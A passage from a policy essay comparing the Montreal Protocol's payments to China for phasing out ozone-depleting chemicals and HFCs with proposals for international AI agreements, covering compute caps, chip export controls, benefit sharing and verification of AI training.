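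Cooperation on HFCs continued for a while. In December 2023 the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates held a summit on methane and other greenhouse gases, where governments reaffirmed the Multilateral Fund's $965 million budget, according to NS Energy's *US, China, and UAE convene summit to accelerate actions to cut methane*.

Industrial advantage is the strongest of these explanations because it accounts for both the early timetable and the producers' cooperation, although diplomacy better explains the timing of China's acceptance. Since 2021, China has introduced controls without waiting for a large HFC grant, which supports the industrial explanation.

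### What China has done since

The ministry began by controlling production capacity, as it had with earlier chemicals. From January 2022 it barred companies from building or expanding plants that make five of the main HFCs for controlled uses. The ban took effect only in the last of the three baseline years, after much of the expansion had happened.

China introduced quotas in 2024. That year's national production quota equalled the full baseline, the most the treaty allowed, so it complied with the freeze but did nothing to bring output below that level.

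The national plan for 2025–2030 keeps to the same timetable, with a freeze until 2028 and a cut of 10% in 2029. It adds bans on particular uses:

- Since 1 January 2026, manufacturers may no longer use HFCs as the refrigerant in new refrigerators.
- From 2029, the plan restricts refrigerants with a high warming effect in new room air conditioners.

The refrigerator ban was easy to introduce, because most Chinese makers had already changed to isobutane. The ban mainly prevents a return to HFCs.

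The rule for air conditioners will affect a much larger industry. It should lead manufacturers to switch from R-410A to HFC-32 or to propane, which causes very little warming. Propane is flammable, so factories need safer production lines and installers need training. HFC-32 is easier to adopt, but it is still an HFC, so a country that relies on it will have trouble meeting the cuts of 2040 and 2045.

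Almost all developing countries on the earlier timetable met the 2024 freeze, but it was a weak test for China. The 2029 limit will be a stronger test if production has grown to fill the quotas, and the 2035 limit will require real cuts either way.

### Fund money for HFCs

The Fund does not appear to have approved a large HFC grant for China. By mid-2026 the Executive Committee had approved the first stage of national HFC plans in 91 countries, for a total of $171.8 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That total averages $1.9 million per country and is less than China's first grant for HCFC use alone, which was $265 million.

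The Secretariat also lists money for preparing national plans, ratifying the amendment and making equipment more efficient. Together with the national plans themselves, this comes to about $298 million for all developing countries over ten years. China may be among the 106 countries that have received money to prepare a plan, which would be a first step towards a request, but preparation grants are small, totalling $21.6 million.

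When China asks for a larger grant, the rules agreed in Kigali will apply. For countries with the same baseline years as China, the Fund will pay to convert or close only capacity that existed on 1 January 2020, so the plants that firms built during the race for quotas do not qualify for compensation, even though they raised China's baseline.

The Fund is also more willing to pay for better products than it was in the 1990s. In 2024 it set aside $100 million to help manufacturers improve the efficiency of refrigerators and air conditioners while they change refrigerants. It has used $30.9 million of this for 15 projects. Another $40 million will go into a fund that lends to equipment users at little or no interest, to be repaid over eight years. Loans may suit a middle-income country better than grants, since the user saves on electricity and can repay the loan.

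### Should China receive money or contribute it?

China remains an Article 5 country because that status depends on a country's past consumption of controlled substances per person, not on its national income or share of world production. The treaty does not require a country to give up the status when it becomes richer.

In September 2022, the US Senate voted 96–0 for a declaration that China is not a developing country and should not be treated as one, and then approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27. The declaration could not change the treaty, and the treaty's expert panel was still estimating grants for China in 2026.

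Those estimates matter to donors because China's HCFC phaseout alone made up almost a quarter of the $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion that the panel initially estimated for all developing countries and all purposes in 2027–2029.

When governments met in Bangkok in July 2026 to discuss the panel's report, they argued mostly about how to calculate such sums. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada wanted estimates based on what countries actually consume instead of the maximum the treaty allows. The American delegation called the panel's scenarios "maximalist". Australia and the United States said the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates left large sums unspent.

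China joined Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon in calling for a budget that matched the panel's findings. Sollberger and colleagues report that China also questioned the grouping of countries by consumption and opposed using a selective method for individual countries. The panel's low estimate relies on the low prices that China accepted for past conversions, so China could gain tens of millions of dollars if its objection succeeded.

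Donors had a reasonable case on this point, because the Fund is supposed to pay only what a change costs. But China could fairly reply that a country should not lose money for being efficient, especially if others still receive the guideline price.

The delegates asked the panel to use cost data from the past six years, but the revised range was only about 4% lower. The Environmental Investigation Agency recommended a budget similar to the previous $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November, the parties agreed on $695 million, well below all of these figures. Many delegates said this amount did not reflect developing countries' growing needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

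If the Committee cut every country's expected share by the same percentage, China would receive about $160 million to $170 million for HCFCs over the three years. The Committee does not have to divide the shortfall that way, and small countries will press for protection because their fixed costs are high.

The $360 million of new contributions over three years comes to $120 million a year from all donors. The UN scale used to divide it among them caps the largest contributor's share at 22%. At that rate the United States would owe about $79 million in total, or $26 million a year. Congress would have to approve the money.

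China's share of the regular UN budget is about 20%. If it paid the same share of the new contributions, it would owe about $24 million a year. It would lose more than twice that if its grants ended, even after the proportional cut. Donors would also save more by ending payments to China than by having it contribute.

The treaty already permits a voluntary contribution. Article 10 requires developed countries to finance the Fund and adds that "contributions by other Parties shall be encouraged". The EU cited this article in Bangkok. Sollberger and colleagues describe the citation as a reference to developed countries' contributions, but those are compulsory, so the EU may have been hinting that richer developing countries should pay as well.

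China generally responds to such suggestions by saying that it is still the world's largest developing country and that the countries that caused most of the damage should pay to repair it. The second argument is strong for CFCs but weaker for HFCs, most of which China now makes.

China could also keep its developing-country status without taking grants, as the Fund urged South Korea to do. It made a similar compromise in trade in September 2025, when its premier, Li Qiang, said that China would not seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations but still called it a developing country. Doing the same under the Montreal Protocol would leave more money for poorer countries without renegotiating the timetable, but China would give up a large sum and weaken its claim to support elsewhere.

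The dispute will probably return at the next replenishment. The panel expects developing countries to need $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for 2030–2032, according to allAfrica. By then, China will have made its first required cut in HFCs.

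## Payments and technology sharing proposed for AI agreements

Proposals for AI agreements raise the same question of whether China should receive money or contribute it. Most writers who want to reward countries for accepting AI limits have poorer countries in mind. They either expect China to help run and finance an agreement or treat it as a rival that other countries must restrain or reassure. None of the main proposals sets a price for China's acceptance, unlike the 1999 CFC agreement.

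*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much smarter than humans could wipe out humanity. The treaty would stop countries from training more powerful systems, perhaps for decades. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. Council members would pay for the regular budget, so China would start as a donor.

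In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a coalition built around the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits with poorer members and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, but thinks the coalition would be seriously weakened if China were outside it and learned to make its own advanced chips.

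*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists options instead of proposing a treaty. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to widen and speed up other countries' access to the gains from AI. The intended recipients are mostly low- and middle-income countries, which in 2023 meant those with national incomes of up to $14,005 per person. China was slightly below that line, but the paper classes it with the United States as a "frontier AI state", a country whose companies develop the most advanced general-purpose models. So China could be a donor or a recipient, much as it could under the Montreal Protocol.

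In the table, the compensation and sanctions come from Scher and colleagues' draft, the expulsion comes from O'Keefe, and most of the rest comes from Dennis and colleagues.

| What countries would share | Who gives | Who receives | Condition | If a country breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for chips | US government | American owners | The government takes their chips | No effect, because the payment is domestic |
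| Cash and other aid | Countries that gain most from AI | Coalition members, mainly poorer ones | Safety rules and controls on dangerous AI | Expulsion |
| Access to AI models | AI companies or their governments | Mainly poorer countries | Donors may require safety standards | The provider can cut off access |
| Chips and data centres | Governments, donors or cloud companies | Treaty members, or developers in poorer countries | Inspections or limits on use | Loss of cloud access, or sanctions |
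| AI income | AI companies or governments | Mainly poorer countries | Often none; some versions require restraint in AI development | The donor can stop paying |
| Safety methods | Countries with advanced AI | Any country, including rivals | Often none | The giver cannot take the knowledge back |

### Compensation for computing capacity

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone with a connected group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips combined would have to keep them at a declared site. Countries would have 120 days to move existing chips to these sites, where inspectors could check how the owners used them.

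In the United States, the government might do this by taking the chips under the Fifth Amendment, which requires it to pay for private property it takes for public use. This is the draft's closest equivalent to the Fund's payments for closing factories.

At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the government would pay about $3.1 billion for a data centre with 100,000 of these chips, or about three-fifths of what donors had pledged to the Multilateral Fund by the end of that year. But owners would lose much less if they kept the chips and could still run existing models on them, which the draft allows. Under the Fund's rule of incremental cost, they would receive only their lost profit.

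This money would go from American taxpayers to American companies. It might reduce industry opposition, but it would give China no reason to join, and any compensation for Chinese owners would have to come from their own government.

Scher and colleagues also discuss a stricter plan, in which countries would dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them, as China agreed to dismantle the HCFC production lines it closed. A country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others time to intervene. They prefer to keep the chips running under inspection because that would let people keep using existing AI.

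O'Keefe includes cash among the benefits that members of his proposed coalition could choose. The benefits are partly meant to compensate countries for the burden of regulating AI, much as the Fund pays incremental costs. He sets no formula or total, and wants the likely recipients to take the lead in saying what they need. He acknowledges that arms control bodies have had persistent trouble raising money.

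### Access to AI models

A company can let a country use an AI model without giving it a copy. Users send requests over the internet to a model running on the company's computers. They never receive the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. If the country breaks an agreement, the company can close the country's accounts.

A company that provides access to a model keeps its leverage for as long as users need the service, whereas the Fund loses its leverage after paying the last tranche. If the company publishes the weights, however, anyone can copy them and the copies cannot be recalled. O'Keefe warns that a country might join an agreement to receive chips and weights, then leave and keep them. He therefore wants benefits that are useful to the recipient but safe for the other members if the recipient defects.

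Price is the immediate obstacle for many countries. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. That was at least a fifth of average annual income in the countries the World Bank classed as low-income, which had incomes of $1,145 per person or less. Dennis and colleagues suggest government subsidies or lower prices in poor countries, although users elsewhere could disguise their location to get the discount.

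Rich countries could also lend other countries money to buy AI technology. The Export-Import Bank of the United States approved almost $8 million in such loans for American AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023. The loans are also meant to help American companies compete with Chinese ones.

Recipients have reason to worry about depending on a foreign company or government. A country that runs its hospitals or tax office on a foreign model could suffer badly if the provider withdrew it during an unrelated dispute. Dennis and colleagues describe this as a risk of coercion. India demanded CFC substitute technology in 1990 out of a similar fear.

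In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China from their main AI services, so offering access would be a real concession. But China has strong AI companies of its own. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Chips and shared data centres

Dennis and colleagues suggest that several governments could pay for a shared pool of computing power, as European countries paid for the particle physics laboratory CERN. The members would decide who could use it and for what. Alternatively, donors could pay for developers in poorer countries to rent computers from cloud companies.

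Renting cloud access to chips gives donors more control than giving chips away, because donors can change or withdraw the service. The cloud company could also check whether a customer was training a dangerous model. With donated chips, that control would have to be built into the hardware, and Dennis and colleagues say such controls need much more research.

Scher and colleagues offer access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining their treaty. Their draft goes further than a subsidy, because only members could own or operate chips in quantities that might lead to superintelligence. Members would send the treaty's technical body an updated list of their large chip clusters every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval.

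The draft limits what members could do with the chips by counting the calculations used to train a model:

- Below 10²² operations, developers would need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training in writing.
- Above 10²⁴, the treaty would ban training, apart from exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

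Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed, so they would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The draft can therefore leave small groups of chips outside the declared sites. An owner could still cheat by secretly linking several groups, so countries would also have to monitor chip sales.

China would help write and enforce these rules, and could veto changes to them. The transfer rules let members trade chips under supervision, but do not require any member to sell chips to China. A country that broke the treaty would face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If these failed, other members could act to disrupt its work on superintelligence. This threat is far more serious than losing grants or trading rights under the ozone treaty.

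### A share of AI income

The best-known plan for sharing AI income is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and others proposed in 2019. AI companies would promise to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. They would make the promise before they earned the money, when it would cost them little and might improve their reputation.

The threshold could be a fraction of the world's economic output. Suppose a company promises 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. With world output at $110 trillion, the threshold is $1.1 trillion. If the company earns $1.5 trillion, it owes 20% of the $400 billion above the threshold, or $80 billion. A company with ordinary profits owes nothing, so the plan would not help a government that needed money to accept AI limits now.

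OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, under which profits above a cap went to its non-profit parent. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors. Dennis and colleagues suggest making promises legally binding from the start, but a company may refuse to sign a binding promise.

Governments could instead tax AI companies and spend more on foreign aid, or set up an international fund. Under another proposal, a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. But taxpayers may not support large transfers. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid.

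Some versions would use this income to discourage countries from racing to build advanced AI. In a hypothetical example, a country has a 10% chance of winning a race worth $1,000 million, and competing costs $60 million, so its expected gain from competing is $40 million. Donors promise it $50 million to stay out. If the country thinks there is a 70% chance that they will pay, the promise is worth $35 million and it competes. At 90%, the promise is worth $45 million and it stays out.

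Sharing technology could instead make competing more attractive. If the donors' technology raised the country's chance of winning to 15%, its expected gain from competing would rise to $90 million, and the same promise would no longer be enough. Dennis and colleagues warn of this danger, citing models of AI competition by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. Money is less likely to cause the problem, although a government could spend it on chips.

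They intend this offer mainly for countries that do not yet have leading AI companies. They describe a much more cautious possibility for rivals such as China. If the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might share limited benefits to reassure rivals that their basic economic and security interests were safe. China would receive these benefits only after falling far behind, whereas the Fund paid it to join while its CFC industry was still growing.

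Other benefit sharing is meant to win countries over in competition with China. In 2024, the United States promised $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries, and O'Keefe presents his plan partly as an alternative to Chinese development aid. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the two countries strongly affects how AI's benefits spread. A poorer country may therefore receive offers from both the United States and China, while neither offers the other anything.

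### Safety methods

Countries might share safety methods even with rivals, because they benefit when rivals have fewer accidents. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI that helps defend computer networks or detect dangerous diseases. Cyberattacks and epidemics cross borders, so the country sharing the technology also protects itself.

They point to space as a precedent. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data that help them avoid satellite collisions. A collision could endanger everyone's satellites, and sharing the data reduces that danger without requiring much trust.

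A donor that shares safety methods may not need anything in return, but it can't use them to enforce later promises, because engineers keep what they have learned even if their government leaves an agreement. Some methods may also help a developer build more capable systems, so the donor would have to choose carefully which ones to share.

*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes closer cooperation, with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI systems followed by international research into safe ones. A joint project could give China a share of the work and prestige as well as the results. The plan gives less detail on what would persuade China to accept the moratorium.

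### Restricting trade with outsiders

Several proposals combine rewards for members with trade restrictions on non-members, as the Montreal Protocol did. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whether each country regulated AI well enough. Certified countries could refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to them.

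The import ban would cover more than AI products. It could affect a car because an AI system had designed its engine or managed the factory, even if the car contained no AI. The ozone treaty's drafters had put off a similar decision about electronics made with CFCs. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they could not test a finished car to find out which software its designers had used.

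O'Keefe focuses on restricting the inputs to AI. The United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so they could limit access to chips, the machines that make them, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. The coalition he proposes could begin as a version of COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated export controls during the Cold War. It could expel members that broke the rules, cutting off their access to advanced AI hardware and software.

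Scher and colleagues would likewise deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside their treaty. China would help enforce the restrictions under their plan, but could be the main target under O'Keefe's.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how control of computing power could support four arrangements, including national regulation and a treaty against the spread of dangerous AI. It treats the rewards for joining as an open question.

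### What these writers take from the ozone treaty

*The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, makes the most direct case for applying the ozone treaty to digital technology, though it concerns cyberattacks rather than AI limits. It recommends combining rewards with penalties, and highlights the Multilateral Fund, restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty, regular reporting and independent expert panels. It also notes that the treaty initially covered few manufacturers, only 15 by one count.

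Scher and colleagues use the ozone treaty much more narrowly, citing the American law that banned ozone-depleting chemicals as an example of a government carrying out a treaty by restricting private companies. For inspections, limits and declarations, they rely mainly on arms control agreements.

Nuclear treaties are the more common model for AI agreements. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and all members may share in peaceful nuclear technology. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, draws on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. O'Keefe also starts from nuclear policy but concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so controlling them would impose wider burdens.

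Dennis and colleagues look to global health for models of an international AI fund, including Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines. Funds like Gavi provide something their recipients want, but the Multilateral Fund also had to pay factories to stop making profitable products, which is closer to what AI limits would require.

Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention on AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. Countries would first agree on general duties, then add detailed rules in later protocols, as they did with the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol. Villalobos and Maas would include some firm obligations from the start, because many framework conventions have achieved little.

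They also criticise AI proposals that rely on loose analogies, because these can lead governments to copy unsuitable institutions. That objection applies as much to borrowing from the ozone treaty as to borrowing from nuclear treaties. Pfluger had already rejected the Montreal Protocol as a template even for other environmental agreements.

### What China has asked for

China entered the ozone talks asking for money and substitute chemicals, but in its official statements on AI it presents itself as a provider of technology. According to Dennis and colleagues, China made shared benefits a basic principle of its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and promised poorer countries infrastructure and access to AI products.

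The initiative also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. American export controls on chips are the obvious target, though the initiative does not name the United States.

In July 2025 China published an action plan for global AI governance. It calls for more computing infrastructure, open-source technology, common standards and help for developing countries, with a central role for the United Nations. The premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, and said the shortage of chips was an obstacle to AI development. Xi Jinping promoted the organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders that November.

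China wants freer access to foreign technology for itself. In these statements, it does not ask other countries to compensate it for limiting its AI, nor does it offer to cap the training of advanced systems in return for chips. The Multilateral Fund could meet many of China's demands by paying for equipment, but a similar fund for AI could not buy chips that the exporting country refused to sell.

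## Whether the conditions of the ozone bargain hold for AI

Several conditions held at once when donors paid China to give up ozone-depleting chemicals. The cost was modest and measurable, and donors gained more than they paid. Substitutes did the same job, and the technology for them was safe to share. Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced a credible penalty, and scientists could eventually detect cheating.

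A limit on a few dangerous uses of AI would probably be cheap enough to need little or no payment, though some versions would be hard to check. It would be much harder to buy China's agreement to a cap on training the most advanced systems, because each government values AI partly for the advantage it gives over the other.

### Adding the fear of falling behind

China gains from joining an agreement if the extra safety (E), the payment (P) and the penalty it avoids (T) are together worth at least its cost of complying (C). AI adds something to the cost side. If China limited its AI and the United States did not, China could fall behind in military power, cyber defence and any industry that relies on AI. If L is the size of that loss and q is the chance that it happens, the condition becomes

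E + P + T ≥ C + qL

In the ozone talks, L was close to zero because a country's refrigerators keep food cold whatever chemicals other countries use. For AI, L may be the largest term, and q depends mostly on the United States. q is close to 100% if the United States refuses the limit, and approaches zero if it accepts the limit and China can check that it complies. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same.

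China would also gain more safety by accepting an AI limit than it did by joining the Montreal Protocol, because other countries were cutting CFCs whether or not China joined. An AI limit would probably bind both China and the United States or neither, so by accepting one China would limit the United States as well.

### What companies spend and what a limit would cost

The Multilateral Fund approved about $4.49 billion over 35 years. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. That is about 160 times as much, although not all of the companies' spending is for AI.

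Chinese companies spend less, but still far more than the Fund ever did. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, almost twelve times the Fund's total. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Chinese customers bought $2.4 billion of chips from one of Nvidia's older product lines, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

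These figures suggest how much companies expect AI to earn, but they don't measure what a limit would cost. Suppose a company plans to spend $100 billion on data centres that it expects to bring in $130 billion. If a limit takes effect before it builds anything, it loses the expected profit of $30 billion. If it has already built the data centres and can still earn $90 billion by running existing AI models, it loses $40 billion of the revenue it expected.

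The loss from an AI limit could also exceed the spending. A company might claim that its next system would have earned $1 trillion, and nobody could disprove the claim, whereas the Multilateral Fund could at least look up the price of equipment such as a foam machine.

### Two limits compared

An invented example shows the effect of the strategic loss. Under a narrow limit, the United States and China would each bar companies from releasing a model before testing whether it helps people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. Under a cap, both would stop training systems that need more than a set amount of computing power. The amounts are present values to China in billions of dollars, with L set at 20 for the narrow limit and 2,000 for the cap.

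| Agreement | Direct cost (C) | Chance of being left behind (q) | Expected strategic loss (qL) | Safety gain (E) | Avoided penalty (T) | Smallest payment (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow limit | 3 | 10% | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap, United States not bound | 300 | 100% | 2,000 | 50 | 100 | 2,150 |
| Cap, both bound, weak checks | 300 | 20% | 400 | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| Cap, both bound, strong checks | 300 | 5% | 100 | 250 | 100 | 50 |

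China would accept the narrow limit without being paid. It would want $350 billion to accept the cap with weak checks, about 78 times everything the Fund has approved. Better checks would reduce that by $300 billion, and if they brought q down to 2.5%, China would need no payment. When the strategic loss is this large, money probably does more per dollar if it is spent on checking rather than paid to China.

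A government might also refuse to put a price on L, because cash can't quickly replace a lost military advantage the way it can replace a factory's profits.

A similar calculation applies to the United States. Suppose the cap with strong checks would cost it 600, plus an expected strategic loss of 100, and bring a safety gain of 500. The United States would have a net loss of 200 before paying China anything. It would need persuading too, so a payment from Washington to Beijing would make the agreement less likely.

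### Measuring what a country gives up

A limit on AI has some practical advantages over a limit on chemicals. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced systems, while thousands of small firms used CFCs. Inspectors can count chips and calculate how many operations they perform. The direct cost of a rule that requires tests before release is mainly the price of the tests and the income lost during the delay.

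But the number of operations used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger. Scientists could estimate how much ozone a tonne of each chemical destroyed, so donors had a reasonable idea of what they were buying. For AI, Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors confirm that a company stayed under a limit on training operations, somebody still has to show that the limit is related to the risk.

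A fixed cap on computing power would also become less effective over time, because better training methods let developers get more capable systems from the same computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this among the main difficulties for verification. If methods became twice as efficient every year, after five years a fixed cap would allow systems that would need 32 times as much computing power today. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, and China could reasonably ask for more money each time.

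### Whether older AI can do the same job

For most customers, existing AI would be a fairly good substitute for the systems that a cap prevented. A hospital or software company could keep using today's models, and companies could still improve the products built on them. Under the narrow limit, a tested model would do the same work as the untested one it replaced.

The difficulty is in security, where a system's value depends on what the opponent has. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued in November 2026 that American companies must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, an older model is no substitute for a newer one while the other side keeps improving its models.

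A cap on both countries would partly solve this, since neither would need a better system to keep up with the other, but they would still have to agree where to set it. A cap at the level of today's best American systems would let China catch up, which many in Washington would oppose. Beijing probably wouldn't sign an agreement that set a lower cap for China, because that would keep it behind permanently. If China is only about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated, the United States would give up only a small lead under an equal cap, but both governments may think those months matter most.

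### Would the United States gain after paying China?

If advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, even a small reduction in the risk would justify a very large payment. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so cutting the chance of losing one year's output by one percentage point is worth $1.1 trillion, about 245 times everything the Fund has approved. On that reasoning, the United States could pay China far more than any donor paid for ozone and still gain more than it spent.

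That calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The American estimates for ozone were also uncertain, but they showed that the United States would gain enormously even if it cut CFCs alone, so it had decided to give them up before it paid other countries to do the same. The United States has not decided to limit AI. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

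Domestic politics makes a payment to China even less likely. Members of Congress are angry that Chinese companies may buy even older American chips, so Congress is not going to give China money. In November 2026 a House committee published the government's licensing records. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that over 30% of the approved shipments were for firms on a Pentagon list of companies linked to the Chinese military. Eastland and Ford note in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the records gave new arguments to those who want tougher controls.

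China also needs the money much less than it did in 1991, and its companies can afford billions of dollars' worth of chips. Many donors accepted the Fund because poor countries could not pay. That argument no longer applies to China, though donors could still pay its incremental costs.

### Chips as a reward

China most obviously lacks the best AI chips, whose export the United States has restricted since 2022. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is now two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. Rules published the next month capped shipments to China at half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied.

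This was nearly the reverse of the Multilateral Fund. Chinese companies paid for the technology themselves, and the American government took a share of the sales, about $600 million of the $2.4 billion if the charge applied to all of them.

Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that chipmakers applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000. At the 2025 price of an H100, all 3.4 million would have cost roughly $106 billion. Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of the about 950,000 it wanted.

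Then China's own government held up the purchases. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026), the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China.

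Chinese companies evidently want more American chips than their government will let in. The government wants them to buy Chinese chips, and it has good reason not to depend on a supplier that the US government can cut off. An offer of chips might therefore appeal more to companies like Alibaba than to the government that would have to sign the agreement.

A more basic problem with chips as a reward is that they would make it easier to break a cap on training, whereas the Fund paid for equipment that helped factories do without CFCs. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100. If China ran all 879,000 approved chips together at full speed, it would take 19 minutes to pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Chips could be a sensible reward for accepting a narrow limit on dangerous uses, but they would make sense as a reward for accepting a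 cap only if inspectors could see how China used them.

Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how exported chips were being used, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more. China would get chips, rather than a grant, in return for allowing inspections.

Access granted under such a deal would be only partly reversible, because chips already delivered would stay useful until they became obsolete. Rented computing power would be an easier reward to withdraw.

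American policy is moving away from this option. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted chip shipments to data centres in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent computing power. It also imposed extra requirements on overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. Trump has also said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

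Changes in US policy make any American promise less valuable. In under a year, the government went from refusing most applications to considering them individually, and then tightened its controls again.

### Chips as a threat

Trade bans worked under the ozone treaty because Chinese refrigerator makers stood to lose foreign customers. Chip controls already deny China the best American chips, so threatening a ban adds little pressure. The United States could threaten to stop the remaining sales, but Trump has said he would accept no chips going to China, and Nvidia has already stopped shipping them. To regain leverage, the United States would have to offer China better access, then threaten to withdraw it.

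The value of that access depends on how far behind China's chipmakers are. Bessent says they are "probably many years behind". The United States and its allies also dominate the chip supply chain, so a determined coalition could make it hard for China to catch up. But James reports that Chinese-made chips are taking over China's home market, and Trump said of the Chinese, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

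Both accounts may be correct, because a worse chip will still sell if customers can't get the better one. But the threat should weaken as Chinese chips improve. Suppose access to American chips is worth $20 billion a year to China until its own are equally good. At a discount rate of 5%, eight years of access is worth about $129 billion, and three years about $54 billion. If the United States wants to use chips as a bargaining tool, it loses leverage by waiting.

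China can also retaliate against American exporters, which an isolated country outside the ozone treaty could not do. No other country could plausibly threaten the United States with a loss large enough to make it accept a cap. Barrett's account of the ozone treaty relied on most of the world market being inside the treaty, but the two countries that most need to join an AI agreement are also the two largest markets.

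### Could either side detect a breach?

Scientists detected the illegal use of CFC-11 by measuring the air. AI training leaves no comparable trace for outsiders to sample, so an agreement would need other evidence. Baker and colleagues say inspectors must check both that known data centres are doing what their owners declare and that nobody has hidden others. The Fund's audits of China's CFC plants worked well for checking known plants but could not check for hidden ones.

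Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate methods:

- security features inside the chips that record what they have done
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but they depend on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. China's ozone hotline also offered rewards, but an engineer who exposed a secret government AI project would take a much greater risk than the hotline's informants did. The methods that rely on chips and devices would reveal more, but engineers have yet to build or properly test many of them.

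Power measurements look promising for detecting AI training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a statistical test caught most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise found escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computing power to reach the same result. The test works only at data centres where inspectors can take measurements.

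Hidden data centres are the harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that companies have produced 20.2 million H100-equivalent AI chips, and that public information links 15.7 million of them to an owner. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. Hiding 100,000 chips in one place would be difficult, but investigators could not completely rule it out.

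Whether that matters depends on the cap. This table shows how long a hidden facility would need to reach each of two possible caps if its chips ran at full speed. Real training would take longer.

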